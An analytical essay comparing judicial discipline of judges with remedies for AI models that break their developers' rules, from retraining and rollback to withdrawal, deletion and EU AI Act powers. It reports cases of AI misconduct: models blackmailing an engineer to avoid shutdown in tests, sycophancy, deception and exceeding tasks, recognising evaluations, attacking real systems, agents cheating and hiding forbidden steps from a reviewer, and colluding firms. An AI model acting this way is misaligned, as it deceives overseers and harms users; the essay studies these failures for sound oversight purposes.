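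In a press story republished as NASGA's *Elected, experienced judges more likely to be disciplined* (2012), Victoria Henley, then the commission's director, said the commission sometimes gives a judge another chance, usually because the judge has taken steps to avoid a recurrence. That is a sensible reason for leniency, but the published figures do not separate those judges from the rest, so nobody outside the commission can check whether they are less likely to repeat misconduct.

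The California State Auditor's *Commission on Judicial Performance* (2019) examined five years ending in mid-2018, in which the state's judicial discipline commission issued 172 private sanctions and 26 public ones. Of the 26 publicly disciplined judges, 15 had received private discipline before, which had not prevented further discipline, and three received public discipline more than once. Dividing 15 by 172 would not give a failure rate for private sanctions, because some of the 15 judges' private sanctions predated the five-year period and some judges privately sanctioned during it may have reoffended after it ended.

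The audit also suggests that official figures miss repeat misconduct. In 11 of 30 investigations the auditor reviewed, the commission's staff had not taken all reasonable steps, such as interviewing relevant witnesses or asking for recordings. Six of those 11 ended without discipline. The commission also did not search its complaint data for patterns. In one case, it received complaints about serious misconduct on the bench for years before it disciplined the judge.

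The Commission on Judicial Performance calls the twenty-year study "without precedent" on its *Publications* page, which lists no later edition. The most detailed figures on repeat discipline of judges are therefore 17 years old and come from one state.

### The Reuters investigation

In the largest national count, the news agency Reuters in 2020 reviewed 1,509 cases from 2008 through 2019 in which judges resigned, retired or received public discipline after accusations of misconduct, and 3,613 more in which states kept the judge's identity secret. Nine out of ten judges were eventually allowed back on the bench, according to The Week's *Investigation reveals thousands of U.S. judges accused of misconduct*.

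A California judge had sex in his chambers with a former intern and, separately, with a lawyer. A Maryland judge could return to the bench after a drunk-driving arrest only by taking a breath test before each court session. Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, called the system "excessively" forgiving (quoted in National Association of Women Judges, 2020).

The nine-in-ten figure measures how severe the sanctions were. It would be just as high if every reprimanded judge reformed, because milder sanctions are meant to keep judges who can be corrected. Deciding whether leniency was a mistake requires knowing how many of the returning judges offended again.

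IAALS, a research institute on the legal system at the University of Denver, replied to Reuters. Its *Reuters Report on State Judicial Discipline* accepted that the highlighted cases were appalling and that many of the sanctions were too lenient. But it objected to Reuters' claim to have produced a "comprehensive accounting", because Reuters had not given the total number of complaints or estimated how often commissions reached a bad result. California, New York and Texas alone had received more than 5,000 complaints in a single recent year.

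A committee led by Justice Stephen Breyer examined complaints against federal judges and found a problem rate of 2% to 3% for most of them, but nearly 30% for a small group of highly visible cases. A reporter who looks mainly at notorious cases could therefore think the system works much worse than it usually does.

IAALS is right about the missing error rate. The missing number of total complaints matters less, because most complaints only dispute a ruling, and Reuters was examining what happens to judges after a state has acted on their misconduct.

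### Whether other judges are deterred

Measuring deterrence would require knowing how much misconduct judges commit, including unreported misconduct. No such figures exist, but there are figures on how rarely misconduct leads to a public result.

Coe (2019), in *Discipline Rare For State Judges In Sexual Misconduct Cases*, found 43 public determinations since 2008 about sexual harassment or other inappropriate behaviour towards court staff, or about four a year nationwide. At least 22 of the judges resigned or retired during the investigation or soon after the sanction, four were removed, and ten were still on the bench. The consequences were often serious for judges who reached that stage, but so few did that a judge tempted to harass a clerk would have had little reason to expect a public determination.

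A change in the number of sanctions would not show whether deterrence was working, because standards also change. The director of Washington's commission told Coe that she had reread complaints from the 1980s and found some that the commission ignored then but would act on now. When standards rise, sanctions can increase even if behaviour improves.

Better reporting might deter more misconduct than heavier sanctions would. In the 1990s, judges and court staff made 1.6% of complaints to California's commission but 8.1% of those that led to discipline. Lawyers made 7.6% of complaints and 29.9% of those that led to discipline. These groups are best placed to recognise misconduct but also have the most to lose by angering a judge.

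### Whether like cases are treated alike

Judges can learn from other judges' sanctions only if the people who choose those sanctions roughly agree on what misconduct deserves. Gray found 42 cases from 1990 through 2001 in which the reviewing court changed the sanction the commission had chosen or recommended, making it lighter in 22 cases and heavier in 20. In at least 32 cases, some of them among the 42, members of the court dissented over the sanction. Her counts leave out cases where the real dispute was over what the judge had done.

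The differences between courts and commissions do not appear random, despite the nearly even split. Arizona and New Jersey had five changed sanctions each, and the court imposed a harsher sanction in all ten cases. Courts in those states were evidently stricter than their commissions, so judges there could at least have learned that a court might increase an agreed or recommended sanction.

Some of the disagreements were about basic values. In 1992, New York's highest court censured a judge who had sent defendants to jail without bail in at least 24 cases, though he knew the law required him to set it. The majority thought he had acted mainly from compassion for people whose problems did not belong in criminal court. Three dissenters would have removed him, and said far less egregious misconduct had led to removal before. In Nevada, a majority removed a judge who had, among other things,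 borrowed money from court employees and told offenders to give to certain charities instead of paying fines. The one dissenter thought the charges ranged from minor to trivial.

Forty-two cases is small compared with the roughly 1,200 public sanctions that states imposed in those twelve years. But many of those sanctions were imposed with the judge's consent or never reached a court, so the rate of disagreement in contested cases must have been higher.

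Florida's justices have disagreed about whether fines are too harsh or too lenient. Wolf (2006), in *Judicial Discipline in Florida*, describes a judge who had agreed to a $15,000 fine, a two-week suspension, an apology and a reprimand. Two justices considered these sanctions much too harsh and wanted only the reprimand. In other cases, a third justice argued that judges whose misconduct was bad enough for an enormous fine should be removed. Wolf, a judge and member of Florida's commission, adds that precedents from before 1996 are of doubtful use for comparison, because the court could then only reprimand or remove judges.

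California's auditor found no consistent link between the type of misconduct and the discipline that followed. That finding is weak evidence of unfairness, because a type such as "poor demeanour" covers both a single sharp remark and years of abuse.

Figures on who gets disciplined are also hard to interpret, because gaps between groups could come from differences in behaviour, in how readily people complain, or in how the commission treats complaints. In the 1990s, California's yearly discipline rate was 57 per thousand judges in counties with one or two judgeships and 29 per thousand in the largest counties. It was 44 per thousand for judges who were first elected and 30 for those first appointed. Over the full two decades, men were about twice as likely as women to be disciplined. The auditor looked for signs of bias against particular judges or courts and saw no worrying trend. IAALS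 noted that Reuters had not examined whether sanctions varied with a judge's race or gender, or with the kind of commission that imposed them.

### Two theories of starting low

The main arguments for graded sanctions come from outside the courts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a limited resource, such as a pasture, forest or irrigation canal, without ruining it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed graduated sanctions among eight features of long-lasting arrangements. Users who broke the rules typically received a small penalty at first and a larger one if they persisted or did serious harm. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone taking from the common land too early could demand a little money or sake. A persistent offender could lose access to the land and, in extreme cases, be banished.

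A small penalty can be enough in such places because most users are willing to obey the rules as long as others do. The penalty reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. A heavy penalty for someone who broke a rule once, in a bad year, might make that person resentful and less willing to cooperate.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes government agencies' enforcement against businesses as a pyramid. At the base, the agency uses persuasion, and most cases should end there. The higher levels are warning letters, then civil and criminal penalties, then suspension and finally revocation of the firm's licence. The agency moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when the firm complies.

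In this theory, mild sanctions such as warning letters work because firms know that ignoring them leads to severe ones. Intermediate sanctions matter too, because if an agency can only warn a firm or close it, the firm can safely assume that the agency won't close it over a modest violation.

Both theories support a full range of sanctions, but they have different implications for private discipline. A confidential letter can still serve as the lowest level of an enforcement pyramid, because the judge who receives it knows that harsher sanctions can follow. It has much less of the effect Ostrom described, because nobody else sees that the judge was caught. Her theory better supports mild public sanctions, such as the public admonitions that Texas now uses more often.

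The pyramid also depends on a commission imposing harsher sanctions when misconduct continues. Judge Hyde had five sanctions on record before the California commission removed him. A judge who knew that history might reasonably discount a first or second warning. Congress so rarely removes judges that the threat of removal is barely credible.

Neither theory seems likely to apply neatly to judges. Farmers on a shared canal watch one another every day, and an inspector can return to a factory each year, but a judge's misconduct may come to light only once in a career. If a commission learned of only one incident in ten, a judge who kept offending would commit about ten offenses before the first letter and about ten more before the reprimand. Starting with a mild sanction would then expose the people in that courtroom to many more incidents.

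Judges are also few, and formal cases are rare in most states, so hardly anyone sees enough sanctions to learn how the steps work. Because judges are prominent, even a mild public rebuke hurts them, so a reprimand may achieve more with a judge than a warning letter does with a company. But a judge who has a secure term and feels strongly in the right may care less about a reprimand than a firm that could lose its licence cares about a warning.

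Laboratory games can compare rising penalties with fixed ones, but their players usually know the rules, face small stakes and play many rounds, conditions that judicial discipline lacks. A more useful study would follow judges with similar first offences in states that respond differently, such as one that sends a private letter and one that issues a public reprimand, and count findings of misconduct over the next ten years. Commissions already hold most of the records this study would need.

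## What retraining, restriction and withdrawal do to an AI system

Retraining an AI system often improves its behaviour on the test without changing it much elsewhere. Repeat misconduct can therefore be hard to prevent, even though the company behind the system can change it directly and run thousands of tests before anyone uses it again. A commission that reprimands a judge has to wait to find out whether the judge will behave differently.

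Most of these systems are large language models, which generate text and can also operate software. A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. A company that deploys a model also writes instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and decides who may use it and which tools it can operate. Each remedy changes either the weights, the instructions, who may use the model, or which tools it can operate.

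Developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and acknowledges that Claude may fall short. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. An AI norm violation is conduct that breaks one of these published rules, such as deceiving a user or going beyond an authorised task.

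The table lists the measures roughly from mildest to most severe, judged by what users lose.

| Measure | What changes | Who can order it | Speed | Cost to users | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The text the model receives before each conversation | The developer, or a business that builds on the model | Minutes to hours | Usually small | Yes |
| Retraining | The weights | The developer, sometimes because a regulator demands a correction | Under an hour for a small model, weeks or more for a large one with full testing | The model may lose abilities or change its manner | Yes, if the developer kept the old weights |
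| Restriction | Users, uses, tools or permissions | The developer, a business customer or a government | Hours to days | Some people lose access or functions | Yes |
| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the current one | Usually the developer | About a day for GPT-4o | Recent improvements disappear | Yes |
| Withheld release | A planned model does not launch | Usually the developer | Immediate | Users wait longer for something new | Yes |
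| Withdrawal | The model leaves service | The developer or a government | Hours to days | Anything that depends on the model stops working | Yes, while the weights exist |
| Deletion | Someone erases the weights | The developer, a regulator or a court | Days to weeks | Permanent loss of the model | No |

How much users lose is a poor guide to how much a remedy changes the model. Restriction and withdrawal do not change the model's weights, so a model that returns to service has the same tendencies as before. Retraining changes those tendencies if it works, though users may hardly notice.

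Restriction can still be the more dependable remedy, because a model without access to email cannot send threats by email, whatever its tendencies. Misconduct can also have both kinds of cause. After Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's operational security and the models' behaviour.

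### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used two of these measures within two days in April 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Sycophancy was already against OpenAI's Model Spec, so a model in public use had violated a norm.

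Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions is fast because the weights stay the same, but this also means the underlying tendency remains and the instructions can only reduce its effects.

OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to several training changes that had each seemed harmless, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its checks before launch included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its other tests and to good results among a small group of users.

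The rollback worked because the update had introduced the fault and OpenAI still had the earlier version. A rollback can't fix a fault that the earlier version shares. It also discards whatever the update had improved, so the developer will usually want to retrain the model and try again.

### Training on the right action or on the reasons for it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train out a fault it had found the year before. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies, including Claude, had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The threat of removal, which is supposed to deter judges from misconduct, prompted it in these tests.

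The researchers considered whether training meant to make the model behave well had accidentally rewarded such conduct, whether the conduct was a side effect of training to make the model more capable, or whether safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model could reply but not use tools.

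Researchers first generated about 10,000 examples in which an AI had a chance to reach its goal unethically and declined, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table, in which a token is a word or part of a word, compares this result with later attempts.

| Added training material | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
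|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action and more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations look little like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only helps think it through. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like material. The model trained on them also scored best overall on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. These results depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misconduct stayed at 19%.

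Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct on audits that researchers had kept out of the training. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models.

This is worse than a fix that fails, since the developer also loses a warning sign. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research review, makes the same criticism. Sonnet 4.5's good test score was misleading. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model scored 0% for misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests because it was much better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate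 rose to roughly 8%. Training on test-like scenarios may have contributed to that recognition by making such scenarios familiar.

Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as weakness against one known trick. They object to this when the test is a proxy for a much broader problem.

### How far the improvement carries

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. A large set of this material reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good responses.

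In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI reports a much less encouraging result from a similar approach. It trained a model on an earlier study's documents about misaligned AIs. The model behaved worse in settings close to the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic chats and tasks, documents about well-behaved AIs led to about the same scores as documents about badly behaved ones.

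The two results may be compatible, because the companies used different models and different documents. Anthropic's documents described one particular set of values in detail. Such detail may matter, since Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour their earlier training had included.

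Anthropic itself had become more cautious by the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside a model, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey also worries that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will become a less reliable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A developer may therefore have to examine the model's internal activity to tell whether retraining has worked.

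A better score on the test that exposed a violation is weak evidence that retraining has corrected the system. Good behaviour in situations unlike the training is much stronger evidence, though still limited. Kutasov and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% applies only to the tests they had, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

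### Ten measurable failures

Retraining has a better record with faults that researchers can define and score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such faults, including deception, sycophancy, social bias and privacy violations. They had AI agents do the retraining, mostly on small models with public weights.

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before it saw any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and received a score. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved:

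(score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to a perfect 100%. For each failure, the researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the corresponding root. If one share is zero, the mean is zero, so an agent gained nothing by fixing some tests and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

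The top method for each of the ten failures improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the longer conversations designed to provoke misconduct. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This fits Anthropic's experience with the blackmail tests and suggests that a developer should retrain against several versions of a fault at once.

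The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150.

In an early experiment on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The retrained model came close to the released model's scores, though only on the same ten failures.

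Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents built training data to imitate the test, and some concealed a forbidden step to get past the automated reviewer. A developer that leaves retraining to AI agents therefore has to supervise the agents as well.

Clear scores make such supervision easier. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks without clear scores, automated research can look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Some norms are easy to score, such as not making claims that a source does not support. Staying within an authorised task is harder to score, because someone has to decide what the user authorised.

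### A model that never reached the public

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

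CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people expected the model's main advance to be in handling tasks without human help. That made the second fault especially serious, since nobody is there to stop a model working alone when it exceeds its instructions.

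GPT-6.1 Astra broke norms, but only in tests. OpenAI's decision not to release it was a precaution based on observed misconduct, much like refusing to appoint a judge after a bad background check. Users lost nothing, since they still had GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Withholding a release does not stop a company's own staff from using the model. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, which would require restricting internal use.

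### Two models offline for almost three weeks

Withdrawal is more disruptive because people already rely on the model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was formally a restriction, but it led to a withdrawal. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to check nationality on that scale, so both models went offline worldwide.

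The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the risks were no different from those of other models already on the market. It also disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

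About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. For those organisations, the withdrawal had become a restriction. Both models returned to service on July 1.

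The government said it was concerned about what people might get Fable 5 to do, so its order was a precaution, like the interim suspension of a judge. But California's commission needs substantial evidence of a serious threat before it suspends a judge while charges are pending. The Commerce Department used a kind of letter to exporters that, according to Just Security, the government does not make public, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether a narrower measure would have been enough.

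The order's legal basis was also uncertain. An analysis in Lawfare described it as the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered the use of a model, while export law normally covers transfers of technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department probably could not have avoided this problem by classifying the models as controlled items. The category that would have covered model weights depended on a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

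Earlier in June, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the June action turned the administration's "voluntary framework" for advanced models into licensing in all but name. The framework was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Developers could not look up which models it covered, so they could hardly predict what would lead to the next withdrawal.

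The government could take these models offline because Anthropic alone controlled public access to them. Developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running the model. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people switch.

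### Corrective powers in the EU

Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers systems that customers already have. A provider could correct a system by retraining it, though the Act does not prescribe this method.

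Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can investigate a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If they find a breach, they can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, they can restrict or prohibit the system. This escalation follows the pattern of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

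Article 93 covers general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding, much as a conduct commission can settle a case by stipulation. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

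Only some of these powers were usable in late 2026. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 20 was due to apply from the same day, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it and the other high-risk duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, national authorities can use Article 79 mainly against breaches of rules already in force, such as the Act's bans on certain AI practices.

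All three articles apply only if a system breaks the Act or creates a risk. A model could violate its developer's published rules without doing either, and the developer would then decide alone whether to act.

### Deleting a model or keeping it

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained orders requiring companies to destroy models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

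Those orders were a response to the companies' misconduct. The models may have worked as intended, but letting the companies keep them would have let the companies profit from data they should not have used.

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, came closer to a response to an AI system's own conduct. According to the FTC, the chain's facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the models built from them, and could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban probably protected customers more than the deletion did, because without the ban Rite Aid could have bought another system with the same fault.

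Deleting a model that has broken a norm adds less protection than the severity of the measure suggests, because withdrawal already keeps the model away from users. Deletion also removes the risk that someone will steal the weights or that a later manager will put the model back into service, which matters more for a dangerous model than for one that flatters users. But it destroys evidence of what was happening inside the model when it acted, which the investigations Lindsey describes often depend on.

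In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It can therefore reverse a withdrawal in principle, and researchers can return to an old model when a later one shows the same fault. The commitment does not entitle users to regain access to a retired model, and an order to delete a model would presumably override it.

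## Choosing a proportionate response to an AI norm violation

A developer that knows what each remedy does must still decide which one fits a violation. The protective purpose of judicial discipline suits AI systems because developers can apply it without settling whether a model can deserve punishment. A factor from judicial discipline is worth keeping if it helps predict further harm or choose the remedy that will prevent it.

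### Which judicial factors carry over

Of the factors used in judicial discipline, harm is the easiest to apply to AI systems. A developer can ask how many people a fault affected, how badly, and whether the damage is reversible. Alaska's supreme court also counts potential injury, and a developer has to do the same to act on a fault seen only in tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A pattern of misconduct is easier to establish for a model than for a judge, because a developer can put the model back in the same situation many times and count how often it repeats the violation, while a conduct commission has to wait for more complaints. Repeated tests can also show that a good result was misleading. In one of several security incidents at Anthropic in 2026, a model broke off an attack once it realised that its target was real, but when researchers re-ran the episode, it usually continued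 the attack.

Prior incidents should count too, but the record has to carry over to any later version with the same fault, even if the model's name changes. Developers release new versions every few months, often with much of the same training. If each version starts with a clean record, the same fault can look like a first offence every time.

A model has no private life, so the distinction between official and private conduct matters less than the access the model had. Using that access for something nobody authorised resembles a judge exploiting their office.

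Length of service has no clear counterpart in AI systems. Courts expect experienced judges to know better, but a model's weights normally stay the same while it is in service, so it doesn't learn from a year of answering questions. A year without complaints is some evidence that a fault is rare, but that is already considered when assessing whether a violation is part of a pattern.

Intent is much harder to transfer to AI systems. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text does not reliably show why they acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* reviews ten cases of alarming behaviour that had benign explanations, but a model's own innocent explanation can be wrong. Investigators learn more by changing the facts of the scenario and running the model again. If the model stops when the evidence of real harm is clearer, it may have acted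 from ignorance, and better information might be enough. If it continues, its behaviour needs correcting whatever it believed.

Expressions of remorse from a model predict very little, because it can produce a fluent apology on request. It is more useful to test whether the fault persists after a correction, in new situations unlike those the developer used for training.

Assessing cooperation in an AI case means asking whether the model concealed what it did and whether monitoring can still detect it. It also means asking whether the companies involved kept records and handed them over. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an AI agent used. Without logs, an investigator may be in much the same position as the New York commission after Jordon Lilley destroyed his emails.

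### Scale, copies and shared responsibility

Suppose a model gives one biased answer in every 100,000 conversations and holds 10 million conversations a day. It would give 100 biased answers a day, or about 36,500 a year, and no judge hears enough cases to make that many biased rulings.

Such a fault is also easy to miss. A developer that ran 1,000 random test conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

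Judith Eiler received credit because only a small share of her cases involved proven misconduct. The same reasoning would excuse almost any fault in a widely used model, so the total number of violations has to count as well as the rate. But a large total doesn't automatically justify a severe remedy. Withdrawing the hypothetical model would prevent 100 biased answers a day but also 10 million conversations, nearly all of them sound, and its users might turn to a worse model. Retraining before the next update is probably enough if the bias affects film recommendations, but if it affects advice on setting bail, the developer should restrict that use at once.

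Every copy of a model shares its weights and therefore its faults. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs of one security test, the attacks were closer to a single decision repeated than to independent misconduct by four judges. Suspending one copy achieves nothing, because the next copy would probably do the same, but a successful correction reaches every copy that the developer controls.

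Copies of the same model are used in different circumstances. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a bank account, so restricting particular uses can be more proportionate than withdrawing the model.

In judicial discipline, the same person commits the misconduct, receives the sanction and has to change. With an AI system, the model acts, the developer trains it, and a deployer (the business that puts it to use) often chooses its tools and instructions. A fine has to go to a company because a model has no money. A retraining order has to go to whoever holds the weights and can train them. An order to remove a tool may be best sent to the deployer.

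Finding the cause of a violation helps identify who should remedy it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* distinguishes three kinds of cause: system-related, such as dangerous training data; contextual, such as hostile instructions planted in material the model reads; and cognitive, such as misunderstanding a request. The developer is responsible for training data. But if a deployer let a model read untrusted messages and also make payments, retraining alone would leave those careless permissions in place.

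### The EU's factors for fines

Article 99 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter XII*) lists ten factors that national authorities must consider when they fine a company. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a shorter test for companies that provide general-purpose models. The table compares both with the judicial discipline methods from Washington (*Deming*), California, Michigan and Alaska.

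| Factor | Judicial methods | Article 99 | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | California and Alaska | Yes, including how many people | Under "gravity" |
| Repetition or duration | All four | Duration | Duration |
| Intent or negligence | All except *Deming* | One of the ten factors | Required for any fine |
| Cooperation | California and Alaska | Yes | Not listed |
| Previous violations | All except Michigan | Not listed | Not listed |
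| Remorse | All except Michigan | Only as action to reduce the harm | Not listed |
| Offender's finances | None | Size, turnover and market share | Turnover affects the maximum |
| Commitments to the regulator | None | Not listed | Yes |

The intent in question is the company's, so an authority does not have to decide what a model meant to do.

Arizona's supreme court refused to consider what a suspension would cost Jacqueline McVay, but Article 99 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to consider a company's size and turnover. The difference makes sense because a fine that would ruin a start-up might be trivial for a large firm. Under Article 99, authorities also consider how they learned of the violation and whether the company reported it, which gives companies a reason to disclose.

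Article 99's failure to expressly list previous violations as a factor is harder to defend. An authority could still consider them as "any other aggravating or mitigating factor", but a repeated violation is one of the clearest signs that a milder measure failed.

The EU AI Act is also much more lenient than judicial discipline toward those who mislead investigators. Under Article 99, a company that gives authorities false information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million or 3% for most other violations, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited AI practices. A judge who lies to a disciplinary commission can be removed even if the original misconduct was minor. Regulators depend on companies' answers at least as much as commissions depend on judges' answers, so the low limit is a weakness.

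Article 101 gives the company a hearing before the Commission fines it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, much as a state's highest court can change a judge's sanction.

None of these factors settles what should happen to the model. A company can pay a proportionate fine and leave the fault uncorrected.

### AI agents that faced sanctions

Researchers have also imposed sanctions on AI agents directly, in simulations. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) set up a market with two firms, each run by a profit-seeking language model. In every round the firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as total output rose. The models could collude without exchanging messages by each specialising in a different good.

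The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each across six pairings of models. The first had no rule against collusion, and the second added a written ban to the models' instructions. In the third, an automatic detector checked for signs of collusion and triggered escalating sanctions: a warning, fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and a temporary suspension from the market. A firm that went back to competing could have its sanction reduced.

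The study's condition for deterrence is

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earned an extra $100 and the chance of a sanction were one in four, for example, the sanction would have to cost at least $400.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule, 44.4% with a written ban and 5.6% with sanctions. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it.

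The detector's findings led to 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The system rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. In 81 of the 90 runs, at least one firm received a warning or heavier sanction, so the threat of sanctions was rarely enough to keep both firms from incurring one.

The drop in severe collusion is large. But the researchers measured collusion by market concentration and specialisation, which the detector also used, so the models may have learned to avoid those signs. The study is good evidence that sanctions can work where a written ban does not. It is much weaker evidence that sanctions need to escalate, because it had no condition with a heavy fine from the start.

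*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that sanctions almost completely failed to prevent repeat offences in a simulated town, where ten agents using the same Grok model could rob, threaten or attack one another. In the study that made reporting easiest, the sanctioned agent offended again after 49 of 57 sanctions, typically within one simulated hour. Seven of the other eight sanctions came just before the run ended, leaving little time to reoffend.

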